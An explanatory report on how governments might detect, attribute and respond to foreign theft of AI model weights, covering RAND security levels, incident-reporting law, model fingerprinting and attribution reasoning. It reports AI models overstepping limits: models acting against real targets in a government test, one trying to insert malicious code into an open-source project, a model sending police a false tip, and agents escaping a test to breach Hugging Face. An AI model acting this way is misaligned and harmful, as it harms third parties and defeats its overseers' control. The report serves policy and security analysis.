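# How governments can respond to the theft of AI model weights, and how a response can escalate

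## What weight theft is and why governments would answer it

Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained artificial intelligence (AI) model. Anyone with the weights and suitable computers can run the model. Weight theft means copying them out of the developer's control without permission, by hacking, through an insider or by physical access to the machines that store them. If the thief is a foreign state and the model is among the best in the world, the theft concerns the developer's government as well as the developer. Officials then have to confirm that the theft happened, find out who did it and decide how to respond, which could mean anything from a private protest to cyber sabotage of the thief's AI programme. Most of the literature deals with the United States and China, but the reasoning applies to any two rival states.

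### What the thief gets

A language model converts text into numbers, puts them through many layers of multiplication and addition, and calculates a probability for each token (a word or part of a word) that might come next. The weights are the numbers it multiplies by and adds. They start out random, and training adjusts them repeatedly until the output is good. The developer then has a file of weights, terabytes in size for the largest models, that holds what the model has learned.

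*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 study by the American research institute RAND, treats a model's weights as the combined result of every expensive part of AI development: computing power, data and better training methods. It cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, two leading models of 2023. Someone who copies the weights file gets such a model without having to assemble the inputs needed to rebuild it.

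RAND counted only two things that a thief would still need: computing power to run the model, which it put at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words), and the architecture, the plan of how the model's layers fit together. The architecture is harder to keep secret than the weights, and a thief might work it out from the weights themselves. In practice, a state with large ambitions needs more. A few servers will run one copy, but a military or research programme that wants to run thousands of copies needs a data centre full of advanced chips. The developer's software for running the model efficiently and letting it use tools is also separate from the weights, so the thief needs engineers who can write a substitute. A country with its own AI industry has such people. These needs affect how soon and on what scale the thief benefits, and some government responses target them.

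The developer's restrictions also stay behind when weights are stolen. Classifiers, separate programs that screen requests and answers, do much to stop a commercial model from helping with a cyberattack. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's commentary on a document from the developer of the Claude models, notes that two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, have identical weights. Anthropic released Fable 5 for general use, with broader classifiers, and limited Mythos 5 to invited users because of its skill at offensive hacking. A thief who copied the weights of either would therefore have the restricted model, Mythos 5.

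Without its usual safeguards, such a model may act against real targets on its own, as the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, found in July 2026. The institute ran one challenge 122 times across several models with internet access. In ten of the runs, the models took a total of 19 such actions, 17 of them by Mythos 5. In the worst case, the model tried to slip malicious code into an open-source software project.

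Such abilities are the main reason a government would treat the theft of a model as more than a company's loss. An opinion piece from the first half of 2025, The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, argues that stolen models could strengthen Chinese military and cyber operations, speed up Chinese AI research and let Chinese companies undercut American ones. It says the most valuable targets would be models that developers use internally and have not released, and that American leaders might learn what those models could do only after they were stolen. The piece's capability figures are long out of date, but events have strengthened its central point. On 2 December 2026 the US National Security Agency warned that undisclosed discoveries by leading AI companies posed a "significant threat" to cryptographic systems. A thief who took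 the models behind such discoveries might be able to make the same discoveries.

The case for responding is weaker when the thief already has a comparable model, because the harm depends on how much better the stolen model is than the best one the thief could use anyway. The blogger who reviewed Anthropic's document thinks GLM 5.3, a Chinese model outside any such restriction, is about as capable as Mythos 5. If that is right, a Chinese agency would gain little by stealing Mythos 5.

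Nobody can recall stolen weights. The developer still has the original, but the thief can duplicate the stolen file onto any number of disks, including disks that aren't connected to a network. Misuse of a model through the developer's own systems is easier to stop. In an April 2026 incident, contractors at data-labelling firms got hold of a key that let them use Anthropic's models, including an early version of Mythos, for roughly two weeks. Once Anthropic learned of it, containment took 90 minutes. Anthropic could shut the contractors out because they never held the weights, whereas a developer whose weights are stolen has no key to cancel. A government can make the copy harder to use, or make the thief regret taking it, but it cannot undo the theft. Time helps somewhat, because the developer keeps improving its own model while the stolen version stays the same.

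### Distillation and stolen ideas

Distillation means training a model on another model's outputs. It copies abilities without taking the weights, and in 2026 it became the subject of a dispute between Washington and several Chinese AI companies. The distiller still has to pay for training, and gets only an approximation of the original model. RAND lists distillation among the routes to stealing a model, but it differs from weight theft in ways that matter to a government deciding how to respond. A distiller can often work as an ordinary customer, and the developer can respond by closing accounts or making the outputs less instructive, defences that don't work against someone who already has the weights. Anthropic, for example, rewrites some of its models' visible reasoning into shorter paraphrases to prevent successful distillation attacks, which it defines as those that collect roughly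 10,000 or more transcripts and bring a real improvement on tests of high-risk skills.

Tighter customer checks and better defences against distillation may increase the risk of weight theft. In its August report, Anthropic reasoned that these measures make every other way to use its models without safeguards harder, so stealing the weights becomes more attractive by comparison. A thief could also combine theft with distillation. A contributor to The Cipher Brief describes a "take and transfer" approach, in which Chinese developers would steal a large model and distil it into small, cheap ones, reducing their need for the advanced chips that American export controls restrict.

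The theft of code or research ideas also differs from the theft of weights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a sequel to RAND's study of weights, examines the techniques and know-how that make AI systems better. These are spread across source code, documents, messages and people's heads, and a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen can be enough to pass one on. A thief who obtains them learns how to build better models but must still find the computing power to train them. Weights are easier to guard, because a developer can keep them in a few places and monitor access. They are also easier to describe in an accusation, because the accuser can name a particular file, from a particular company, that the accused either has or does not have.

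### RAND's five security levels

The likelihood of theft depends on the attacker and the defence. RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, listed 38 ways to get at a model's weights, and estimated which kinds of attacker could use each. From this work it drew up five security levels. Each level is defined by the kind of attacker a system should withstand, and includes the protections of all the levels below it.

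| Level | Attacker the system should stop | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Hobbyist hackers, untargeted mass attacks |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts | Skilled individuals, capable groups on low-priority jobs |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Major criminal groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
| SL4 | Leading state hackers in their standard operations | Agencies able to run more than 100 such operations a year |
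| SL5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | The handful of targets that such a state puts first |

SL3 requires two independent layers of security, SL4 requires four, and SL5 requires eight. At SL5 the weights must also sit on a network with no connection to the outside world, except where the developer needs them to serve customers. RAND wrote that a system at one of the first four levels "can likely thwart" the attackers that level is meant to stop, but that a system at SL5 "could plausibly be claimed" to do so. In mid-2024 RAND judged that SL5 was not yet possible, and expected that reaching it would take help from the national security agencies. A first revision of a standard for that level, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, has since appeared, but building data centres that meet it will take longer.

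The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed deeply about SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 measures were enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. The scale is therefore least certain at the levels that matter most for theft by a major power.

### Where the leading laboratories stand

On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that security reviews had placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3. The newspaper got the ratings from two people familiar with the matter (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*). It also quoted former officials by name. Brianna Rosen, who served on the White House National Security Council and has studied both companies' practices, said that the companies were "not even fully at Rand SL-3".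 Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, saw a mismatch between the risks the laboratories describe and what they spend on security. Reuters could not independently verify the report.

Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to the company's internal systems. This is a fair objection to a precise grade, since outsiders can overlook defences and holes alike. But it barely weakens the broader conclusion, which Anthropic had itself reached in August. In its risk report, Anthropic described protections against criminal groups, hacktivists and corporate spies, but put sophisticated insiders and state attackers who chain together novel zero-days (software flaws the maker does not yet know about) outside their scope. It wrote that no frontier developer, including Anthropic, meets the higher standard of protecting against them.

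The exclusion of insiders predates the report. In May 2025 Anthropic amended its Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties its safeguards to its models' abilities. The relevant security standard had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", and the amendment widened this to all state-compromised insiders and all sophisticated ones. RAND's SL3 covers insider threats, so a company that excludes sophisticated insiders could well fall just short of it.

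Anthropic lists ten controls on its weights, including approval by two people for access and a cap on the rate at which data can leave its systems. The cap works because the weights file is so large. At an illustrative rate of one megabyte a second, copying a single terabyte would take about eleven and a half days, which gives defenders time to notice. Outsiders can't easily judge how well the controls work in practice, because the public version of the report omits the caveats on six of them. Anthropic also expects the problem to get harder, because new data centres of uneven quality keep adding places to attack and models are improving faster than defences.

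The threat comes from insiders as well as hackers. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI has recruited from the CIA and walled off parts of its offices, and that Anthropic has hired former intelligence staff to watch for risks among its own employees. Anthropic told investors in its stock market listing documents that people using false identities had already applied for jobs there and that it expected more. Meta keeps its main AI group in a building that other staff cannot enter. These measures suggest that the companies take state espionage seriously, but they do not amount to SL4.

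### The public record

The International AI Safety Report 2026, an expert review backed by many governments, identified no confirmed weight theft as of December 2025. No government or company appears to have confirmed one in the year since. The press reports of December 2026 discuss how exposed the laboratories are to theft but mention no actual theft.

There have been some related cases. In 2024 RAND counted one instance, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time had leaked irreversibly, citing press reports about Meta in 2023 and the French company Mistral in early 2024. Those models leaked to the public, so no government had a foreign thief to respond to. Two other cases involved ideas and documents, not weights. In 2023 an intruder got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and saw details of its designs, and in 2024 American prosecutors charged a former Google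 employee with stealing AI trade secrets.

The absence of a confirmed theft is weak evidence that none has happened. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the most advanced state attacks they knew of had never become public. Such attackers usually stay inside a network for years before anyone finds them. There may have been a theft that only the thief knows about, or that the victim has kept quiet.

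No state is publicly known to have responded to a theft of AI model weights. Analysis therefore relies on analogies with earlier cyber espionage and sabotage, on exercises in which participants play through an invented crisis, and on written scenarios. All three need some caution. Unlike the blueprints, personnel files or source code taken in earlier espionage, a stolen model can itself do work for the thief, including breaking into further systems, and we can't tell from past cases how a government would react to that.

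### The terms of a response

Cyber espionage means entering a computer system to copy information without damaging the system. Cyber sabotage means entering a system to damage, disrupt or degrade it, or whatever it controls. Stealing weights by hacking is espionage, because the developer's model still works as it did before. Several of the possible government responses are sabotage, and a large part of the worry about escalation is that a government would be responding to copying with damage.

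Escalation is an increase in the intensity or scope of a conflict that at least one side considers significant. For example, the victim may regard its operation as a measured reply to a serious theft, while the government that stole the weights considers the theft ordinary spying and sees the reply as an unprovoked attack.

A government can respond to weight theft by denying the thief the benefit or by punishing the thief. Denial might involve destroying the stolen copy or cutting off the chips needed to run it. Punishment is meant to deter this thief and others from future thefts, and it can succeed even if the thief keeps the weights. Some measures serve both aims, and governments do not always make clear which one they have in mind.

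The choices open to a government run roughly from the mildest to the most forceful:

- keeping silent in public while repairing the defences and watching what the thief does
- protesting privately, or accusing the other state in public
- expelling diplomats, prosecuting individuals, imposing sanctions or tightening export controls
- carrying out a cyber operation against the stolen copies or the networks of the people who took them
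- sabotaging the other state's AI development more widely, which the proponents of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) want states to threaten in advance as a deterrent to any bid for AI dominance

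## Confirming the theft and estimating what the thief has gained

Copying a file leaves the original unchanged, so a developer may not notice that its weights have been stolen. It learns of the theft only if someone finds traces of the copying or the copy itself.

A theft is most likely to leave traces in the developer's own network records. They may show an unexplained flow of data, or an account opening files it had no reason to touch, but an intruder with enough control over the machines can alter them. In October 2026 three US agencies, including the National Security Agency, published voluntary guidance in which they asked AI developers to keep tamper-resistant logs, preserve evidence and reconstruct what happened. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, explains that the guidance is mainly about AI agents that overstep their limits, but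 the same logs would help after a theft.

An insider who took the weights may confess, or a colleague may report them. Either can give investigators the date, the method and the name of a contact, though an insider who confesses may leave out details that would increase their punishment. A spy agency may also intercept foreign officials discussing the model, or find the file on a network it already watches. This is the most direct evidence that the thief has the weights, but it is also the hardest to use, because showing it to anyone may reveal how the agency got it. Finally, the thief may release a model that looks suspiciously like the stolen one, probably months after the theft.

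Discovery can be slow even when no foreign agency is hiding the evidence. In July 2026, a model that Anthropic was testing sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. By Hoefer's account, the company detected this in late September and told the police in early October. RAND's experts warned that a skilled spy could stay hidden for years.

### How the government finds out

The developer will often know about a theft before its government does, and whether it must tell the government depends on where it does business. The clearest duty to report comes from the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed. It gives them five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. Kodama and Chen (2026) point out in *Frontier AI safety regulations*, a guide for laboratory staff, that this explicitly includes the copying of model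 weights out of the company. The company must then send updates at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days of its resolution. Enforcement began in August 2026. However, Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that a July 2026 breach, in which OpenAI's agents escaped a test and broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, was reportable under the EU's AI Act, but that future incidents may not be.

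American law requires less. California's SB 53 requires a report of unauthorised access to weights only if it leads to death or injury, and allows 15 days to make it. New York's RAISE Act, in force from 1 January 2027, cuts the deadline to 72 hours. But according to *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026), the RAISE Act and a law in Illinois both define a reportable incident exactly as California does. An earlier New York State Senate text had listed the theft of weights as a separate reportable incident, if it gave evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. Arnold and Llerena want theft to be reportable even if nobody has been hurt, because once people have been hurt, the government will know anyway.

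No broad federal duty fills the gap, according to Merken and Scarcella's (2026) Reuters explainer, *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* If a foreign state stole an American company's weights, the company could therefore have to report the theft to the EU within five days without having to report it under these state laws. In a similar case, the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI notified the EU, but Californian officials said the incident fell below their reporting threshold, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*.

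The White House has pressed companies to report breaches promptly but has not changed the law. In October 2026 its AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, warned them that "delayed notification" would not be tolerated, and put Emil Michael, a defence under secretary, in charge of building a channel for reporting breaches and hacks. The task force discussed no new laws or rules at its first meeting (White House account, cited in Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). A company would have good reason to report a theft to the government, since only the government can pursue a foreign state. But it would also have a reason to wait for its lawyers, because plaintiffs and prosecutors could learn from a candid report what the company knew and when.

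A 2015 law protected companies that shared threat data with the government until Congress let the protection lapse in January 2026. A presidential memo of 7 December gives agencies 12 months to encourage voluntary reports and propose ways to reduce the liability companies can face for making them (Stan, 2026, *President Donald Trump memo gives agencies 12 months to boost cyber threat sharing*). A bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, the *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), would require developers of the models it covers to report a theft of weights, or an attempt with a credible prospect of success, within seven days and to name any suspect they had. Courts could not use the report against the company, and a company that failed to report would risk fines of up to $2 million a day.

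### Comparing a suspect model with the original

If a rival releases a model that resembles the stolen one, the developer can test whether it derives from the stolen one. Model fingerprinting is a way to find features that identify a particular model. A provenance test uses such features, or a statistical comparison, to determine whether a suspect model derives from that model. Checking for identical files is rarely enough, because the thief will probably have changed the copy. The thief may have fine-tuned it (trained it further on new examples), pruned it (removed some of the weights), quantised it (stored each number less precisely) or merged it with another model.

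Testers who have the suspect model's weights can compare them directly with the original's. But a thief can shuffle the rows and columns of a model's matrices in ways that cancel out, so that the file looks different and the model behaves the same. *SELF* (2025) instead compares singular values and eigenvalues, quantities calculated from a matrix that many such rearrangements leave unchanged. In tests on Llama 2 7B, a small model from Meta, and six fine-tuned descendants, the method recognised even the heavily trained descendants, some of which two versions of an older method missed. Weight-based fingerprints hold up less well against pruning. *AttnDiff* (2026) uses the model's attention, which determines how much each earlier word counts, and its similarity scores stayed at 0.9879 or above (1 is a perfect match) after pruning that made two weight-based fingerprints collapse.

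Often the tester can only query the suspect model. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025) describes a test for this case. It samples the suspect's answers, estimates how far their distribution is from the supposed parent's, and checks whether that distance is smaller than it would be between unrelated models. A developer can also plant a fingerprint in a model before any theft. *CTCC* (2025) trains a model to give a telltale reply only when a certain relation holds between several turns of a conversation, which a thief is unlikely to trigger by accident.

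The rate of false matches matters most to a government, and many of these methods don't guarantee a limit on it. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) tries to provide one. Its test returns a list of models from which the suspect may derive, with a chosen level of confidence that the list is complete. In one experiment with two true relatives among 50 candidates and an allowed error rate of 5%, the list was complete in 96% of trials and held 2.1 models on average. Since only two models belonged on the list, the test must have added a wrong one roughly once or twice in every ten trials. That is accurate enough to justify an investigation, but weak evidence if it is the only basis for sanctions.

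Much of this research uses small public models and standard alterations. *EverTracer* (2025), for instance, removes between 5% and 20% of a model's weights, and *The Shape of Ownership* (2026) removes up to 50%. A rival state with a large AI industry could do much more to a stolen model, including distilling it into a new one. The new model would have its own weights, so comparing them with the original's might reveal nothing. The new model might still give similar answers to the original, but that could also happen if the rival had distilled the original as an ordinary customer, without stealing anything.

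All of these tests also need access to the suspect model. If a company sells a stolen model, anyone with an account can send it questions. Fingerprinting is least likely to confirm the thefts that most worry governments, in which a spy agency runs the model on an isolated network to look for software flaws or speed up weapons research. The agency publishes neither weights nor answers, so a fingerprint would help only if the victim's own spies brought back a copy of the file or a sample of its output.

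### Assessing the damage

Once officials believe that a theft took place, they need to estimate what the stolen copy is worth to the thief. They can start by checking whether it is complete. The volume of data that left the network gives a first estimate, but a small transfer could still contain a whole model if the developer also keeps compressed versions. A model stored at 4 bits per number instead of 16 takes up a quarter of the space and still works. An incomplete copy may also be useful. Engineers who deliberately remove parts of a model often retrain it afterwards to recover lost abilities, and a thief with enough computing power could try something similar. If the stolen file was encrypted, officials also need to find out whether the thief took the key.

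Officials next need to know what the stolen model can do. The developer can test its own copy, and should do so with the safeguards off. If the model is already on sale, much of this testing has been done. An unreleased model may have had little testing, so officials could be measuring its skill at hacking or biology for the first time after another state has it. They also have to compare it with the best model the thief had before. Whatever the comparison shows, the thief can take its time searching the stolen model for inputs that defeat its safeguards, then use them against the developer's public service. The developer can stop these attacks by retiring the model.

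Officials also need to estimate the thief's computing power. If one copy of the model needs 16 advanced chips (an illustrative figure), a data centre with 16,000 can run a thousand copies at once, and a laboratory with 160 can run ten. Export records, satellite pictures of data centres and intelligence on chip smuggling can help officials estimate the thief's total supply of chips. The total matters less than how many chips the thief is willing to divert, because chips running the stolen model are unavailable for training the thief's own.

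The developer will overtake the stolen model with its next release, perhaps within weeks, and defenders with access to the same model can find and repair some of the flaws it could be used to exploit. But the thief will keep benefiting until its own laboratories have a model as good. That date sets the time limit for a response, and the victim can only estimate it.

### An invented case

This example uses made-up numbers, which later sections reuse. A state steals the weights of a model that its own laboratories would have matched eight months later. The response window, the time between the theft and the moment the thief would have reached the same ability unaided, is therefore eight months. The victim takes one month to discover the theft, two to establish who did it (attribution) and one to prepare an operation against the stolen copies, so four months of the window have passed before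 the victim can act.

Suppose the thief benefits equally in each of the eight months. After the four-month delay it has already had half the benefit, so even an operation that destroys every copy on the first day denies it only the other half. With a lead of *L* months and a delay of *D* months, a response can deny at most (*L* − *D*)/*L* of the benefit, here (8 − 4)/8. If discovery took five months instead of one, nothing would be left to deny. Preparing the operation during attribution would save a month and raise the share to five eighths, but the government would have to start planning an attack before it had identified the thief.

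An error in estimating the lead changes the result just as much. The same delay leaves a fifth of the benefit if the thief was really five months behind, and two thirds if it was twelve months behind.

Benefit is unlikely to arrive evenly, and its timing can matter more than anything the victim does:

| How the benefit arrives | Share left to deny after four months |
|---|---|
| Evenly over eight months | 50% |
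| Highest at first, falling steadily to zero at month eight | 25% |
| Four fifths in the first two months, the rest evenly | about 13% |
| None for three months, then evenly | 80% |

The 25% figure applies to a thief whose own models improve steadily. The stolen model's advantage is the gap between it and the thief's best model, and by month four that gap has halved. Half the time is left, and the advantage starts that period at half its original size, so a quarter of the benefit remains. The figure is closer to 13% for a thief that rushes to find software flaws and break into as many networks as it can. It is 80% for a thief that lacks the chips or software to run the model at scale and needs three months to get them, which is why assessing the thief's computing power deserves so much effort.

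The victim is worse off if the thief uses the model to speed up its own research. Suppose the thief's laboratories work one and a half times as fast with the stolen model. After four months they have done six months' work. If the operation then destroys the stolen copies and the laboratories return to their old pace, they finish the remaining two months' work on their own equivalent at month six. Had the victim done nothing, they would have finished after five months and ten days. A perfect operation therefore delays them by about three weeks, and they still finish two months earlier than they would have without the theft. If the stolen model doubles their pace, they have their own equivalent by month four, when the operation is ready.

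Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *AI Emergency Preparedness*, imagined a model that makes research ten times as fast. At that rate, eight months' work would take about 24 days, and the thief would no longer need the stolen file by the time the victim discovered the theft. This assumes that the thief has enough computing power to run all the experiments the model proposes, which it may not. But even modest acceleration weakens the case for a slow but perfect response to the stolen copies.

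### What governments have prepared

Wasil and colleagues examined how well the US government could detect and respond to three AI emergencies, including a theft of weights. In their theft scenario, a leading American developer has built a system that can carry out AI research by itself, and plans to pause for at least a few months until it has adequate safeguards. Intelligence agencies have seen signs that foreign states know about the system. Before the safeguards are ready, a foreign power steals the weights, probably with an insider's help, and uses them to build stronger systems. That power may then lose control of those systems or use them to attack other countries.

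The paper concluded that after a theft the government "has few options", and that containing the copies might need an agreement among everyone who holds them. It added that an attack is easier to detect once it has happened, but that detecting it is then less useful. It focused mostly on preventing theft by locking down the data centre, warning off the suspected attacker, disrupting its operations in advance, or moving the most dangerous research into a secure national laboratory. This may be too pessimistic about later measures, since a thief short of chips can lose much of the benefit, as the 80% case shows. For a model that greatly speeds up research, though, the arithmetic supports the paper's conclusion.

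They also listed preparations that would shorten the delay, including a staffed hotline, government auditors inside the companies, clear responsibilities for each agency, written plans with agreed triggers, and regular drills. Some of these are now partly in place. The task force formed in October 2026 has until about mid-February 2027 to settle how the government should handle advanced AI, and Michael's reporting channel would partly serve as a hotline. Six companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, have agreed to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December, as Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. But those auditors will work for the companies, and Wasil and colleagues wanted government inspectors like the ones stationed at nuclear plants.

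None of these measures is a plan for responding to the theft of weights. Such a plan could settle in advance who tests the developer's copy, who estimates the thief's supply of chips and who may authorise a response. In the hypothetical case, if the thief's benefit arrives evenly over time, each month the plan saved would deny the thief another eighth of that benefit.

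## Establishing who did it

Attribution takes two of the eight months in the invented case. Investigators work from the machine that received the weights to the person who operated it, then to that person's organisation, and finally to a government. Lin (2016), in *Attribution of Malicious Cyber Incidents*, observes that some factual doubt remains at every stage, and that naming the party ultimately responsible also raises legal and political questions. Thieves can't be confident of staying hidden, however, and Lin thinks this risk makes it possible to deter them.

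Rid and Buchanan (2014), in *Attributing Cyber Attacks*, argued that attribution is a matter of degree, whereas many earlier writers had treated it as a technical puzzle that investigators either solved or failed to solve. Attribution improves with the investigators' skill, time and sources, and gets worse the more careful the intruder is. Rid and Buchanan expected confidence to fall as an inquiry moves from how the intruder got in to who ordered the intrusion and why. Still, attribution succeeds more often than its reputation suggests. Egloff, in *Publicly attributing cyber attacks*, notes that investigators have attributed much of the significant activity.

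### From machine to operator

Investigators usually start with the server that received the weights, but the thief rarely owns it. Intruders take over strangers' computers or rent servers in other countries, so the server's location shows little about who sent the commands. If the server was rented, the company that owns it may have registration and login records. Groups also reuse servers to save money, so a server seen in an earlier intrusion may link that intrusion to the theft.

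Software can also link intrusions if few people have it. Researchers were reasonably certain that the same people wrote Stuxnet, which damaged Iranian nuclear centrifuges, and Duqu, a spying program, because the two shared modules that weren't widely available. Common tools are much weaker evidence, because some suppliers equip several hacking groups with the same software, and once a tool leaks, anyone can use it, including people who want to frame its original owner.

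Investigators also look for habits, such as the hours intruders work, their language settings and their slang. In 2014 the United States charged five Chinese military officers with hacking, and the indictment described equipment that was active during Shanghai office hours and inactive at lunchtime, overnight and at weekends. Rid and Buchanan think clues from both working hours and language are worth collecting, but warn that intruders can easily fake them. Planting clues that incriminate someone else is called a false flag. It can succeed even if it deceives no intelligence service. The Cipher Brief notes that the aim may be to make the public doubt the accusation, which weakens the political will to respond.

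The most convincing public evidence tends to come from intruders' mistakes. In 2014 Nathaniel Hartley, a researcher at the security company CrowdStrike, used registration data to link an intruder's nickname, "cpyy", to a real name, Chen Ping. An online photo album had a folder called "office", and details in the pictures matched the Shanghai headquarters of a Chinese army unit. Rid and Buchanan found this convincing because several sources agreed, but the leading security companies disagree about how much weight such personal evidence deserves.

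### From operator to organisation

Without a trail like Chen's, investigators need more than the victim's own records to connect an operator to an employer. In the case of Moonlight Maze, a large intrusion into American defence and research networks discovered in 1998, a military team added intercepted communications and human sources. It also checked old overhead pictures of suspected buildings to see whether anyone had recently installed communications equipment. The team attributed the intrusion to the Russian government with reasonable certainty by combining these sources, and an AI developer has nothing comparable to them.

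The type of data stolen can narrow the list of suspects. Stolen card numbers suggest criminals, and stolen military plans suggest a spy agency. Stolen model weights narrow the list less, because a criminal could sell them, a company could use them to compete, and a state could put them to military use.

States also hire outsiders to hack for them. Lee (2026), in *Dark models*, describes a group the FBI calls QTFY, which worked for a company in Nanjing whose clients included China's Ministry of State Security and the Chinese army. Evidence that such a company stole a model's weights would not show which client, if any, had asked for them. *Honing Cyber Attribution* proposes assessing when a state is likely to delegate hacking, to correct for cases where technical methods wrongly attribute an intrusion to a state.

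Theft by an insider is similarly hard to attribute. An employee who copies the weights may want money, resent the company, sympathise with another country or fear that its agents will harm relatives there, and may have several of these motives at once. A payment from abroad shows that there was a buyer, but not whether the buyer ordered the theft or only heard of it afterwards. Rid and Buchanan consider an insider more likely when the intruder needed proprietary knowledge that is hard to get, and advise against ruling one out at the start.

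### From organisation to state

Under international law, a state is responsible only for conduct attributable to it. The International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, set out the main rules on attribution in 2001. A state is responsible for the conduct of its organs, such as its army, ministries and intelligence agencies, even when officials exceed their authority or disobey instructions. It is also responsible for bodies that its law empowers to exercise governmental authority, and for private persons who carry out the act on its instructions or under its direction or control.

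The International Court of Justice has interpreted control strictly. In 1986 it held that American funding, training and equipment for the Contra rebels in Nicaragua did not by themselves make the United States responsible for the rebels' abuses. The United States would have been responsible only if it had effective control of the operations in which the abuses took place. The war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia applied a looser test of "overall control" to organised armed groups, but the court kept its stricter test in 2007. A state can also become responsible by adopting an act as its own, as the court found Iran had done after militants seized the American embassy in Tehran in 1979.

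Under these rules, a state may be responsible for one theft and not for another that looks the same to the developer. The state is responsible if its army's hacking unit copies the weights, or if its intelligence agency instructs a contractor to get that particular file. If the contractor steals the file on its own initiative and sells it to the agency a month later, the theft probably isn't attributable to the state, unless buying and using the file amounts to adopting the theft. If an employee sells weights to a foreign agency, the state's responsibility for the theft depends on when the agency became involved. Investigators may have strong evidence of who holds the weights but very little about that date.

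No treaty sets a general standard of proof. The International Court of Justice requires stronger evidence for graver charges, and in its 2007 genocide judgment it required evidence that was "fully conclusive". A government rarely has to persuade a court before it responds. But if it justifies its response as a countermeasure and targets the wrong state, it has itself acted unlawfully, even if the mistake was sincere.

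### Weighing the evidence

Bayes' rule is a way to update a belief when new evidence arrives. It multiplies the odds that the suspect is guilty by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the suspect is guilty than if the suspect is innocent:

odds after = odds before × P(evidence if guilty) / P(evidence if innocent)

In the invented case, officials begin 60% confident that a particular rival took the weights, which is odds of 60 to 40, or 1.5. Investigators then find a hacking tool that the rival's agencies are known to use. They estimate the chance of finding it at 60% if the rival is guilty and 20% if someone else is, a ratio of 3. Multiplying the odds by 3 gives 4.5, which is a probability of 4.5/5.5, or 82%.

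The investigators then learn that the tool leaked a year earlier. Other hackers may now be using it, so the chance of finding it if the rival is innocent rises from 20% to 50%, and the ratio falls to 1.2. This lowers the odds to 1.8, a probability of 64%, which is only four percentage points above the officials' original confidence.

The starting figure matters as much as the evidence. An agency that began at 30% would reach 56% with the original ratio and 34% after the leak. Two agencies could therefore interpret the tool in the same way and still disagree about who stole the weights. The starting figure comes from judgements about motive and past conduct, which are easily biased. Rid and Buchanan imagine Saudi investigators who trace an attack to Shia activists in their own country and assume, on thin evidence, that Iran was behind them.

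It's also easy to count the same evidence twice. If the intruder kept the rival's office hours, which is twice as likely if the rival is guilty, officials might double the odds of guilt from 4.5 to 9 and report a probability of 90%. This is correct only if the hours and the tool are independent clues, and anyone framing the rival by planting its tool would probably copy its hours too. An intercepted conversation between the people who ordered the theft is much harder to plant. If it is 20 times as likely when the rival is guilty, it raises the probability of guilt to 97%, even after the leak.

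Rid and Buchanan would distrust these percentages. They hold that no technical routine can calculate attribution, and warn that "abstraction can conceal a lack of insight". The ratios used here are guesses, and those in a real case would be too. The arithmetic is useful for checking an argument, such as one about how far confidence should drop after a leak, but it can't give a president a reliable figure.

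### How much confidence a response needs

Different responses depend on different facts, as Lin points out, and mistakes do different amounts of harm:

| Response | What the government needs to know | Likely result of a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Repairing defences | How the thief got in | Wasted effort |
| Private protest | Which state is probably responsible | Embarrassment |
| Public accusation | Which state is responsible, with a case that others will believe | Lost credibility |
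| Prosecution | Which person did it, beyond reasonable doubt for a conviction | An innocent person charged |
| Sanctions | Which organisation or official took part | Harm that the government can partly reverse |
| Operation against the stolen copies | Who has the copies, and where | Damage to an innocent party, and possible retaliation |
| Wider sabotage of an AI programme | Whether the state itself is responsible | A conflict with a state that did nothing |

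No official scale links these responses to percentages. American intelligence analysts use "likely" for probabilities of 55% to 80% and "very likely" for 80% to 95%, so the leaked tool lowers the rival's guilt from "very likely" to "likely". At 64%, officials could reasonably raise the theft in private and prepare other options. Sabotaging another country's data centres would be reckless, because there is more than a one-in-three chance that it is innocent.

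Waiting for better evidence reduces how much of the thief's benefit a response can deny. Suppose the operation against the stolen copies is ready after four months, when half the benefit can still be denied, but officials are only 64% sure who has them. If they act at once and the operation works perfectly, they deny an average of 32% of the total benefit, with a 36% chance of attacking the wrong state. If they wait a month for evidence that establishes whether the rival is guilty, only three eighths of the benefit can still be denied, and the average falls to 24%. Losing those eight percentage points to avoid attacking an innocent state is worthwhile if the evidence will arrive within the month. If it doesn't, officials who keep waiting for it could use up the whole response window.

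### Private or public attribution

Once a government is confident it knows who stole the weights, it has to choose whom to tell. If it speaks only to the thief's government, that government can back down or bargain without public humiliation, and the accusing government is under less pressure to retaliate. But a private protest doesn't warn other developers or rally allies.

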